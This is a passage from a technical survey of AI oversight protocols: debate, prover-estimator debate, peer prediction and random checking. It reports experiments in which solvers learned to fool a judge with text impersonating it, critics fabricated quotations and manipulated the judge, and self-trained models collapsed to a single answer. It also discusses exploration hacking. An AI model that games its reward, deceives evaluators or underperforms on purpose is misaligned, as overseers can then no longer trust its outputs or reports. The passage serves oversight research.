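The judge therefore needs about 23 bits for a computation with a million operations, and about 43 for one with a trillion. The paper also proves that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

But the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds any error. Obfuscated arguments are a problem because real debaters may not find the error. The paper leaves open whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between language models scale as predicted.

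Doubly-efficient debate also can't handle arguments that are too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short enough for an AI to follow even when a version that a person can check would be far too long to produce. In code review, the AI that wrote the code would have to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The original debate proposal was attractive partly because it avoided this work by exploring only a small part of the argument.

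### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate also explores only part of the argument, but it doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks a claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* only has to say how likely each one is to be true. To earn much reward, the prover must show that these probabilities are wrong and say in which direction.

The protocol has two main settings. The *depth*, d, is the number of times the prover breaks down a claim. The *stability value*, ρ, limits how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the main claim.

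1. The prover answers the question yes or no.
2. The estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "the claim holds if most of these do", determines how they settle it.
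5. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
6. The protocol draws a set of answers using those probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. A bet of "too low" pays the current stake times this result minus the earlier probability. A bet of "too high" pays the same amount with the sign reversed, and "about right" pays nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
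7. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 3 to 6 repeat for it with a stake ρ times as large.
8. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. This judgment settles the final bet, which has a stake of 1.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the initial reward is 1/256, and the stakes are then 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. For the final check, the prover must give its evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to what has happened.

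Suppose a dishonest prover makes an obfuscated argument by breaking a false claim into 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither player knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that the main claim is false, so they are consistent with giving it an initial probability of zero.

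The prover now has to choose a subclaim and bet. Suppose it bets that 99% is too low, and the next step reveals whether the subclaim is true. It wins 0.01 times the stake in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 times the stake in the other, for an average of zero. Betting that 99% is too high also averages zero. The prover can't profit on average without knowing something about where the flaw is.

### Stability and the drug trials

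A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. If all 100 subclaims are true, the estimator can still say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. It then denies a true claim while being off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so the prover's bets earn little. The protocol must prevent an estimator from being very wrong about a claim while being almost right about each of its subclaims.

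A breakdown is *ρ-stable* if the estimator's probability for the main claim is within ρδ of the truth whenever its probabilities for all the subclaims are within δ of the truth. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

Suppose a debate is about whether a drug works, and the claim holds if more than half of 90 trials support it. If 60 do, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. An estimator that wants to cast as much doubt as possible can say that a random group of 15 might be wrong. Each supporting trial has a one in four chance of being in that group. If the estimator gives this scenario a 20% probability, it is wrong by only 5 percentage points about each trial, so the stability value is 20/5 = 4. If only 46 trials supported the drug, a single mistake would overturn the conclusion and the value would be 46. For the argument with 100 subclaims that must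 all hold, it is 100.

The growing stakes make up for these smaller errors. Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 3, and the estimator gives a true claim a probability of zero, which denies the prover the initial reward of 1/256. The honest prover bets "too low", and the estimator must either correct itself and lose the bet, or give subclaim probabilities that support its false estimate. In the second case, it must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim, and the prover selects that subclaim for the next round.

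| Where the estimator starts telling the truth | Stake | Smallest remaining error | Estimator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Round 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Human judgment | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

Wherever the estimator stops, it loses at least four times what it gained from the initial lie. Spreading the correction over several rounds doesn't help. The estimator does best by being honest from the start, so an honest prover can count on at least 1/256.

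### The error in the earlier version

Versions of the paper before July 2026 had an error in the main theorem, caused by their definition of stability. The old definition limited the estimator's conditional probabilities, meaning its probability for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected definition limits its overall (marginal) probability for each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the corrected version, found and fixed the error.

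In the drug trial example, if the estimator can be wrong by at most 5% about each trial regardless of the earlier answers, it can give at most about a 2 in 10 million chance that 15 or more of the 60 supporting trials are wrong. If the limit applies only to the overall probability for each trial, the estimator can group the errors and raise that chance to 20%. An argument that looked almost perfectly stable under the old definition has a stability value of 4 under the new one.

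The correction also affects a hopeful result in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which reported a proof that claims with enough independent supporting evidence have stable arguments. The idea, which goes back to von Neumann, is to take a majority vote so that individual errors cancel out. Errors could shrink at each level of the argument under the old definition, but under the new one even a unanimous set of trials has a stability value of about 2, because an estimator can suppose that half of them fail together. More trials don't reduce this value further, so errors can still double at each level.

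### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts. They concern an average over many questions, such as those used in training.

*Completeness* protects an honest prover. Suppose that on all but a fraction γ of questions the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, and that on all but a fraction γ the argument is ρ-stable. Then the prover has a strategy that, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, earns an average of at least

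1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does, even if the estimator has unlimited computing power.

*Soundness* limits a dishonest prover. For every prover strategy and every margin η above zero, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. The number of basic operations the estimator performs is at most proportional to q × 2³ᵠ × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each round and n is the length of the question. A basic operation may include a call to the prover.

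The proof builds the estimator step by step, starting with uninformative probabilities. At each step, it looks for a test, based on the prover's own behaviour, that can distinguish these probabilities from the truth. If there is one, it adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference and looks again. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test can distinguish them by more than the chosen margin, and the procedure stops. Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one.

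Theorem 6.2 applies these bounds to the Stackelberg equilibria described earlier, in which the prover commits first. Suppose that, for some small ε, the solvability and stability conditions each hold on at least a 1 − ε fraction of the questions, and set η to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. A pair of strategies counts as an equilibrium if neither player could gain as much as η by changing strategy. Then in *every* such equilibrium, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly.

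If the prover answers a fraction w of the questions wrongly, soundness limits its reward to about (1 − w)/ρᵈ⁺¹. It could earn about (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest. If w is too large, the prover would gain more than the tolerance allows by switching to honesty, so the strategies can't be an equilibrium.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's guaranteed reward | 1/256, or about 0.004 |
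| Guaranteed accuracy | 75% |
| Gain that counts as "too small to matter" | less than 0.0002 |
| Factor 1/η² in the estimator's cost | about 26 million |

The 25% allowance for errors consists of 10 percentage points for questions without a solvable, stable argument, 5 for the estimator's margin, and 10 for the players' failure to reach an exact equilibrium. Raising the guaranteed accuracy to 95% requires ε = 0.01, which increases the factor 1/η² to about 655 million. Keeping ε at 0.05 but doubling the depth to 6 increases the factor to about 107 billion.

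The number of subclaims matters even more. The factor 2³ᵠ is 262,144 with six subclaims per round and about 10⁸¹ with the 90 drug trials, so the theorem is of no practical use for the trials even though the argument is stable. The prover would have to divide the trials into small groups, which would add depth and could change the stability value.

The bound can also exceed the computation needed to check every subclaim. An argument with six subclaims per round and a depth of 3 ends in only 216 subclaims. Checking all of them would take far less computation than the bound allows the estimator, though it would take 216 human judgments per question instead of one. More depth doesn't reverse this comparison when ρ = 4, because each extra round multiplies the bound by at least 16 and the size of the full argument by 6. The bound grows more slowly than the full argument only if q is larger than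 ρ². The bound is an upper limit from a proof, so a trained estimator might do well with much less computation, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

### What "every equilibrium" covers

The theorem is a form of full implementation with some tolerance for error. It doesn't make the equilibrium unique, since the prover can still choose among sound arguments. It also doesn't establish which questions the prover gets wrong, so an overseer with one critical question among thousands could get 75% accuracy overall and a false answer on that one.

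The order of commitment matters because if the estimator committed first, the prover could search for its mistakes and profit from them, whether or not the prover's answers were true. The bounds also cover Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. An honest prover is guaranteed a certain payoff against any estimator, so in equilibrium the prover must earn nearly that much. Against an estimator that responds well, it can do so only with mostly correct answers.

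Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend approximating the prover-first order in training by updating the estimator several times per prover update. The theorem doesn't establish that this training procedure will reach an equilibrium.

The theorem also assumes that an honest prover has a suitable argument available. Without one, soundness still limits the rewards for false answers, but an honest prover may also receive too little reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as failing safely, because the overseer can see from the prover's low average reward that training hasn't worked. However, the overseer doesn't get access to something the prover knows.

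People disagree about how often this would happen. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes said the protocol doesn't solve the examples that originally motivated the problem. She had always seen the main difficulty as recognising honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, and an overseer can reject both to avoid being fooled. She also objected that the old definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected definition allows some accumulation, but the guaranteed reward falls as ρ rises.

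Mathematical proofs are an awkward case because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. In the primality example, the honest debater would naturally offer a proof that the test works, which is as fragile in this sense as the liar's list of intervals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the less precise ones. This seems sensible, but many practical arguments also depend on every step, and few have machine-checkable proofs.

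The players also need to be well matched, as in the original form of debate. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the estimator needs to know what the prover knows, which might require letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context.

Finally, the players must care about this reward enough not to trade it for something else. In the example, the incentive for honesty is small compared with the reward from the last bet alone, which can be as high as 1. An honest prover earns about 0.004 per debate, while one that always lies earns at most about 0.0002 against a suitable estimator. A prover might accept this loss if it had even a modest outside reason to prefer a false answer. The developer could multiply all the rewards, but this would also multiply the random variation from one debate to the next.

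### Checking a random subclaim

The October 2026 protocol from Li and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems by removing the probability estimates. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the process repeats until a person judges the final subclaim.

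In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 60 trials that Alice says support the drug. If her conclusion is false, at least 15 of those 60 answers must be wrong, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. After three rounds, the chance of catching her is at least

1/ρᵈ = 1/64.

Bob doesn't need to know where the mistake is or anything about Alice's strategy. Repeating the debate 191 times would catch a false answer with at least 95% probability. If each round had 90 subclaims, checking the whole argument would require 729,000 human judgments.

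If Alice has a suitable argument for the true answer and can answer its subclaims, she always wins by being honest. If she gives a false answer to any question, Bob can win with probability at least 1/64. So no exact equilibrium includes a false answer to a question where honesty would guarantee her a win. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. However, a liar can win a single debate with probability up to 63/64. An approximate equilibrium that ignores gains of 1/64 could therefore include lies, unless the overseer repeats the debate or increases the penalty for being caught.

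Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from human answers. For an argument with sensitivity 4 at every step and a depth of 3, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 human answers, even with an honest Bob helping. An argument that depends on every step therefore takes many human answers to check, whatever rules the overseer designs. A protocol could avoid this only by exploiting some known structure in human judgment, and Li and colleagues doubt that the standard mathematical techniques for doing so can be adapted.

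Robust arguments may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, criticise debate for assuming that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They design protocols in which a single prover answers a verifier's questions. These work when the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, or when the source of the judgments has a particular algebraic structure. In the robust case, the verifier can check a sample of the judgments and will probably reject a false claim whatever the prover does. Because there is only one player, the overseer doesn't have to worry about an equilibrium between debaters. But checking a sample isn't enough if the conclusion depends on every judgment being correct.

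### The experimental evidence

Theory has advanced faster than experiments. Barnes and Christiano's debates showed that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but not how often trained AI systems would do so. Irving commented in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes thought researchers should use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and should test whether a protocol gets the right answer very reliably. A small but statistically significant improvement over a baseline wouldn't show that.

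Li and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debate helped some limited AI judges assess other models more accurately. They also cite a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. That system suggests that debate-like training is feasible at scale, but it doesn't show that AI systems can find stable arguments for claims that people struggle to judge.

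In the discussion of the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau proposed a more direct test, in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so checking its validity wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or standard, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

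## Which equilibrium people and AI systems actually reach

A designer who has proved only partial implementation can still hope that the players will reach the honest equilibrium. Honesty seems the obvious choice when players can't talk to one another. Developers also already train language models to tell the truth, and they decide where any further training starts. If this is enough to lead players to the honest equilibrium, bad equilibria matter mostly in theory, and removing them is wasted effort.

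Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a *focal point*. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 often say 1, 50 or 100, although matching on any other number would earn them the same reward. Miller and colleagues thought honesty would be focal in peer prediction, because raters can rarely communicate and many would rather tell the truth. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this with paid online workers.

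### Candy, a clown and four payment rules

Each worker secretly received a candy from one of two equally likely houses. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. A clown then asked the workers which candy they had and set their pay by comparing their claims. The workers played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see a summary of the others' past claims but had no other way to communicate.

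Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, and honesty was an equilibrium under all of them. The table gives average pay per round and the share of games that settled on each kind of play.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Most common uninformative equilibrium | Honest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all say M&M's) | about 5% |
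| 2. Matching pays, both candies alike | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all say gummy bears) | under 4% |
| 3. Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | 11% (random claims) | 0% |
| 4. Identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% (all say M&M's) | 0% |

Gao and colleagues hoped the second rule would make it hard for workers to agree on a lie, because two lies were equally good. About a third of the workers started out honest. But gummy bears were slightly more common than M&M's, so honest workers claimed gummy bears more often, which showed them which lie to coordinate on. Nearly all the honest workers who changed strategy switched to claiming gummy bears every time.

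The fourth rule is closest to the designs that Kong and Schoenebeck favour, in which honesty pays best. It paid honest groups more than three times as much as groups that all made the same claim, but the workers didn't become honest in any game. However, a group could earn more than honesty paid. If three workers claim M&M's and one claims gummy bears, they average $1.15. This is not an equilibrium of a single round, since the odd one out gets $0.10 and could get $0.15 by joining the others, but a group that meets 30 times could take turns being the odd one out. The workers averaged $0.57, so at least some of them earned more than they would have by being honest.

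Another group of workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with only about 15% under the first payment rule. Comparing individuals is fairer than comparing games, because a single dishonest worker keeps a game from counting as honest. Even among the flat-pay workers, only about 30% of randomly drawn groups of three would be entirely honest.

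The flat-pay workers also had no partners and no history to learn from, so the payments may not explain the whole difference. Gao and colleagues point out that honesty took no more effort than lying in their game, whereas peer prediction may be more useful when honest work takes more effort. They also cite a more encouraging result from 2012, in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related scoring method rewarded honesty. But that survey was anonymous, so respondents had little chance to learn a joint strategy. Gao and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that honesty isn't automatically focal for people who play repeatedly and can see which strategies earn more.

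### Do language models find focal points?

Language models can coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gave more than 20 models questions with several acceptable answers and measured how often two models would choose the same one. The models often matched or outperformed people, though they did worse when the obvious choice depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated especially well, which matters for cross-checking because the reviewers may well be copies of one model.

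What stands out to a model can be arbitrary. When Aharon and colleagues let one model reason for longer, its coordination did not improve. It often wrote an elaborate rationale and then picked the first option on the list, even though they had shuffled the options.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested four models in a setting where they could learn from experience. They repeatedly paired up 24 copies of a model and asked each copy to choose a letter from a list of ten. Each copy earned 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered its last five rounds. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

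Some groups favoured particular letters even though their members showed no detectable preference when tested alone. An overseer who finds each reviewer unbiased on its own therefore can't infer what the group will settle on.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. The share of the group needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. An honest convention might be just as fragile, but neither experiment tested this, because no letter or list item was more honest than another.

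### How honest does the start have to be?

The designer's control over the starting point is a better argument for partial implementation than focal points are. How much it helps depends on the payment rule. Suppose that every code reviewer in a large population either reports honestly or always reports "fine", and that training shifts the population towards whichever strategy earns more. Under payment for matching reports, an honest reviewer earns 0.82 with an honest colleague and 0.5 with one that always says "fine". A reviewer that always says "fine" earns 0.5 and 1. If a share x of the population is honest, honesty earns more when

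0.82x + 0.5(1 − x) > 0.5x + (1 − x),

which requires x to be above about 61%. A population that starts out 70% honest will become entirely honest, while one that starts at 50% will end up reporting "fine" about everything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for chance agreement removes this threshold. Honest reporting then earns 0.32x and "always fine" earns nothing, so even a small honest minority is enough to make honesty the better strategy.

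*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a similar process in a real training method. A model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward for agreeing with the others. In the paper's mathematical model, training with too little exploration almost always ends with whichever answer was most common at the start. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time will therefore almost always settle on the wrong one.

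Exploration here means a pull towards giving every answer equally often. With ten possible answers, a pull weaker than 0.1 on Hwang and Hwang's scale leaves one answer dominant, and one stronger than about 0.28 keeps the answers evenly spread. Between those values, which of these happens depends on the starting point. But exploration that treats all answers alike can't lift a correct minority answer above a wrong majority. When Hwang and Hwang added an exploration bonus to training on mathematics problems, more correct answers survived among the samples, but the model's accuracy on a single attempt fell.

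### A model that learned to agree with itself

A model that starts out mostly correct may also not stay that way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. At each step, the model produced 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and earned a reward for every solution that matched the majority answer.

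This worked well at first. On two of the three training sets, the model improved about as much as one trained on the correct answers. On the third and largest set, its accuracy on held-out tests rose for 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as its reward jumped. By the end, it was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which is equivalent to reporting "fine" about everything. Longer training on one of the other sets also ended in collapse.

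Shafayat and colleagues could detect the failure because they had the correct answers for their tests. They suggest using a small set of problems with known answers, which has to resemble the training problems, to decide when to stop training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar collapse in majority-vote training, where the model put a wrong but consistent answer in the box for its final result. The model's scores on programming and general-knowledge tests barely changed, so an overseer who tested only those subjects would have missed the problem.

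The collapse may happen because training changes all 32 solutions together, whereas equilibrium analysis considers one solution switching alone. If the other solutions are sensible, one that switches to a stock answer will rarely match the majority, so it doesn't gain. But all 32 come from the same weights, so each update changes all of them, even though the training algorithm calculates it as if the other solutions were fixed. If a stock answer happens to win a few votes on hard problems where the sensible answers are scattered, the model becomes more likely to use it elsewhere, and it wins more votes. This account is plausible, though Shafayat and colleagues didn't trace the collapse step by step. They do observe that giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward. Qiu and colleagues' peer-prediction training avoided this kind of drift because it used a fixed set of scored answers.

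Sharing weights can also help the overseer. Bergemann and colleagues' peer-scoring example has a bad equilibrium in which one agent always reports H and the other always reports L. Two copies of a model can't divide the roles this way if their prompts are identical, but they could if each prompt identified which agent the copy was.

### What debate training has produced

Debate is a zero-sum game, so the players cannot both gain by switching to a different equilibrium. The experiments instead test whether trying to win over a fallible judge leads players to argue honestly.

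Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model as both a solver, which answers mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacks the solutions. A weaker model with fixed weights judged whether each solution was correct. For comparison, they also trained a solver with the same judge but no critic, and another on the correct answers.

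The solver trained by debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when trained without a critic and 77.3% when trained with the correct answers. The gain was modest but lasted, because debate largely prevented the solver from learning to fool the judge. Without a critic, it learned to do so, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained tricks such as text that impersonated the judge.

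Kenton and colleagues also began training with a solver instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This supports the view that rewards can move a system towards honest play. They call the test relatively mild, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned disposition.

The critic became less honest. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the judge was weakened further, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to manipulation of the judge unless the designer restricts the players. They note that in concurrent work, Wells and colleagues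 also found that solvers became more accurate while critics exploited the judge.

Whether this counts as a bad equilibrium depends on what the overseer uses. An overseer that discards the debates and keeps the trained solver does fairly well, but the critic's objections could badly mislead an overseer that relies on them. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could detect wrong final answers, but their accuracy measure would not show when a right answer was reached by bad reasoning.

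Other debate experiments provide less evidence about which equilibrium debaters select. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about a text, but assigned them the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy improved, but the debaters could not choose whether to be honest.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on a version of prover-estimator debate and report that the models collapsed into uninformative equilibria. But their measurements suggest that the models barely learned. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and training updated the prover at most 20 times in the main experiment. An estimator that answers "about 50%" because it can't do the task looks much like one in an uninformative equilibrium. Guan and Hou do show that a protocol's incentives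 are of little use if the training signal is too noisy for the models to learn from.

### From a local equilibrium to a global one

At a *local equilibrium*, no player can raise its reward by making a small change, though a larger change might raise it. For example, a critic might be able to win with a new style of argument but never learn it, because every style between its current one and the new one loses.

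Buhl and colleagues' safety case has to get from such a point to an approximate *global* equilibrium. They break the argument into steps and acknowledge that some of them have little support.

| What the developer must show | Support that Buhl and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| Models of realistic size can play an approximate equilibrium | A proof, which the developer would need for the chosen protocol |
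| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Rewards have levelled off and the outputs look reasonable |
| Training can find a global equilibrium in a realistic time | Weak evidence from games small enough to write out as a table |
| The main remaining danger is that models avoid exploring | "Mostly a hunch", with the evidence left blank |
| The models have explored well enough | No reliable method yet, and "a major gap" |

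The second step is the easiest to test, and Kenton and colleagues have begun to test it. A steady win rate is poor evidence that training has settled, because both players might be improving at the same speed. So they matched each version of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for the critic. After about 40% of the run, neither side was improving consistently, and they saw no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies in response to each other.

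This is good evidence of a local equilibrium. It doesn't rule out a better strategy that neither player had tried, because every opponent came from the same training run. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only strategies that a model tries. In a run like Shafayat and colleagues', with 512 solutions per step, a strategy the model uses once in a million attempts turns up about once in 2,000 steps.

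A capable model might also avoid a strategy on purpose, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many arguments from a trusted model and keeping the best. The reward for those arguments would be a rough minimum for what a debater that explores properly should earn. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to create debate models that persistently underperform on some topics but not on others. Without such test cases, a developer can't tell whether a method for detecting exploration hacking works.

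Even full exploration helps only if the rewards favour the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that training is likely to end in obfuscation in some settings, because obfuscation arose naturally in the earlier experiments with human debaters.

### Would more capable systems choose better?

More capable systems should be better at finding whatever behavior the rules reward most, which helps the overseer only if that behavior is honesty. When Kenton and colleagues widened the gap between players and judge by weakening the judge, the solver without a critic learned to fool it sooner, and debate with one critique became less robust. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the loss. It is unknown whether extra rounds would keep working across a much larger gap.

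Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't improve coordination, but this is weak reassurance because they tested arbitrary choices, where there is little to reason about. A system that understood its payment rule could work out that "always fine" pays best and expect its copies to reach the same conclusion.

None of these training experiments began with a model that had learned to pursue its own aims against the overseer. The researchers also had the correct answers, so they could see when training went wrong. A more capable system working on questions that nobody can check could collapse as Shafayat and colleagues' model did while its rewards stayed high.

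Relying on selection is therefore reasonable when training starts from honest behaviour, dishonest coordination earns no more reward than honesty, and the overseer has some known answers that resemble the real task. It has already failed under plain rewards for agreement, in a 7-billion-parameter model with no apparent intention to deceive. A more direct test would train groups of separate models under peer scoring, with some groups starting honest and others already coordinated on a lie, and measure how often each group ends up telling the truth.

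## How a protocol can be given a single equilibrium

An overseer that can't rely on training to find the honest equilibrium can try to change the rules so that no other equilibrium exists. The new rules must give at least one player in each bad equilibrium a reason to leave it, without giving anyone a reason to leave the honest one. There are several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what the overseer has to know.

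### Checking a random sample

In the earlier example of two code reviewers, half the code is flawed and each reviewer is right 90% of the time. Suppose the overseer now investigates a random share c of the code after the reports are in, and pays k for each correct report on that code. It still pays 1 for matching reports on the rest. The reviewers can't tell which code the overseer will investigate.

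On checked code, an honest report is right with probability 0.9 and a lie with probability 0.1, so honesty gains 0.8k on average. On unchecked code, honesty can cost at most 1, which happens when the colleague is certain to say the opposite. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant if

0.8ck > 1 − c, or k > (1 − c)/(0.8c).

If the overseer checks 5% of the code, k must be above 23.75 for the protocol to have a single equilibrium. "Always fine" is the hardest equilibrium to eliminate, because a reviewer that reports a flaw there loses the full matching payment. Inversion stops being an equilibrium once k is above 15.2, because a lone honest reviewer would still match an inverting colleague 18% of the time.

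Most of this bonus only offsets the matching payments. If the overseer paid a flat amount for unchecked reports and inspecting the code cost the reviewer nothing, any positive k would make honesty strictly dominant. Suppose instead that inspection costs the equivalent of 0.02 and k is 1. With flat pay, checking just over 5% of the code is enough, because inspection raises a reviewer's accuracy from 50% to 90%. With matching payments for unchecked reports, the overseer would have to check about 58% to break "always fine".

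*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves that flat pay with occasional checks makes honesty a dominant strategy, using fewer checks than peer prediction needs just to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. This holds for every applicable peer-prediction scheme that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown knew of. They had already used flat pay with checks for peer grading in a large class, and report that it worked well over three years.

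They also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that uses a few checks to keep many graders honest. It arranges student graders in a tree. Trusted graders check only the top layer, and peer prediction gives the layers below an incentive to be honest. With code reviewers, the overseer could check Reviewer 1, pay Reviewer 2 for matching Reviewer 1, pay Reviewer 3 for matching Reviewer 2, and so on. The checks make Reviewer 1 honest, so honesty is Reviewer 2's best reply, and the same holds for each later reviewer. The honest equilibrium is unique, but the reviewers have to know their places in the chain.

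The designer needs true answers for a random sample, a rough idea of the reviewers' accuracy, and to know how common flaws are. If one piece of code in ten is flawed and reviewers are right 90% of the time, a reviewer that thinks it sees a flaw is as likely to be wrong as right, so equal pay for every correct report gives it no reason to report the flaw. The overseer has to pay more for a correct "flawed" than for a correct "fine". Anything up to 81 times as much would work.

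### Letting someone object

When the overseer can't check any answers, it may be able to get a player to expose the others. Maskin's energy example shows how. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose state 2 holds, but Alice and Bob play as if it were state 1, so that the authority chooses oil. By switching from Top to Bottom, Alice can get nuclear power instead, which she prefers to oil in state 2 but not in state 1. Her switch is therefore an objection that she would make only if they were misrepresenting the state. Bob has a similar objection if they play as if it were state 2 when state 1 holds.

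Maskin monotonicity requires such an objection to be available against every false claim that would change the outcome. When players have private information, the objection has to be a whole alternative rule, because nobody knows exactly what the others have seen. The corresponding condition, *Bayesian monotonicity*, requires that for every pattern of lying that would change the outcome, some player has an alternative rule that never benefits that player if the others are honest, but sometimes does if they are lying in that way.

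Yan applies this to the firm with two market analysts. The board wants to leave the market if the senior analyst sees low demand, invest if both analysts see high demand, and otherwise carry on as before. A compliance officer can object when the analysts always give the same report, but nobody can object when they always report the opposite of what they saw.

Yan solves this by giving the firm's chief executive a noisy signal about what the analysts saw. The executive likes investing best and leaving the market least. Suppose that after seeing her signal, she thinks there is a 50% chance that both analysts saw high demand and a 30% chance that both saw low demand. She can propose swapping the decisions that follow two "high" reports and two "low" reports. The swap lowers the chance of investment from 50% to 30% if the analysts are honest, and raises it from 30% to 50% if they invert their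 findings. She would therefore propose it only if they were inverting, so inversion is no longer an equilibrium.

This gives full implementation, though not necessarily a unique equilibrium. The standard theorem Yan uses requires at least three players, at least two of whom must always want to change the outcome. The designer has to know what everyone wants and how their information is related. In code review, a third AI system could play the chief executive's part if the overseer knew its preferences. But an overseer that had the noisy signal itself could compare it with the reports, so the method is most useful when the third system knows something the overseer doesn't.

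A bonus for exposing others can also prevent shirking. *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) studies workers who are paid only if a joint project succeeds. Suppose two AI agents each do half of a project, and the project succeeds only if both halves do. Careful work costs an agent 1 and always succeeds, while careless work is free and succeeds half the time. If each agent earns 2.1 when the project succeeds, it is an equilibrium for both to be careful, but also for both to be careless, because careful work isn't worth the cost when the other half has an even chance of failing.

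Now let each agent check the other at a cost of 0.1. If the other agent was careless, a check finds proof half the time. An agent with proof gets a bonus of 6 if the project succeeds.

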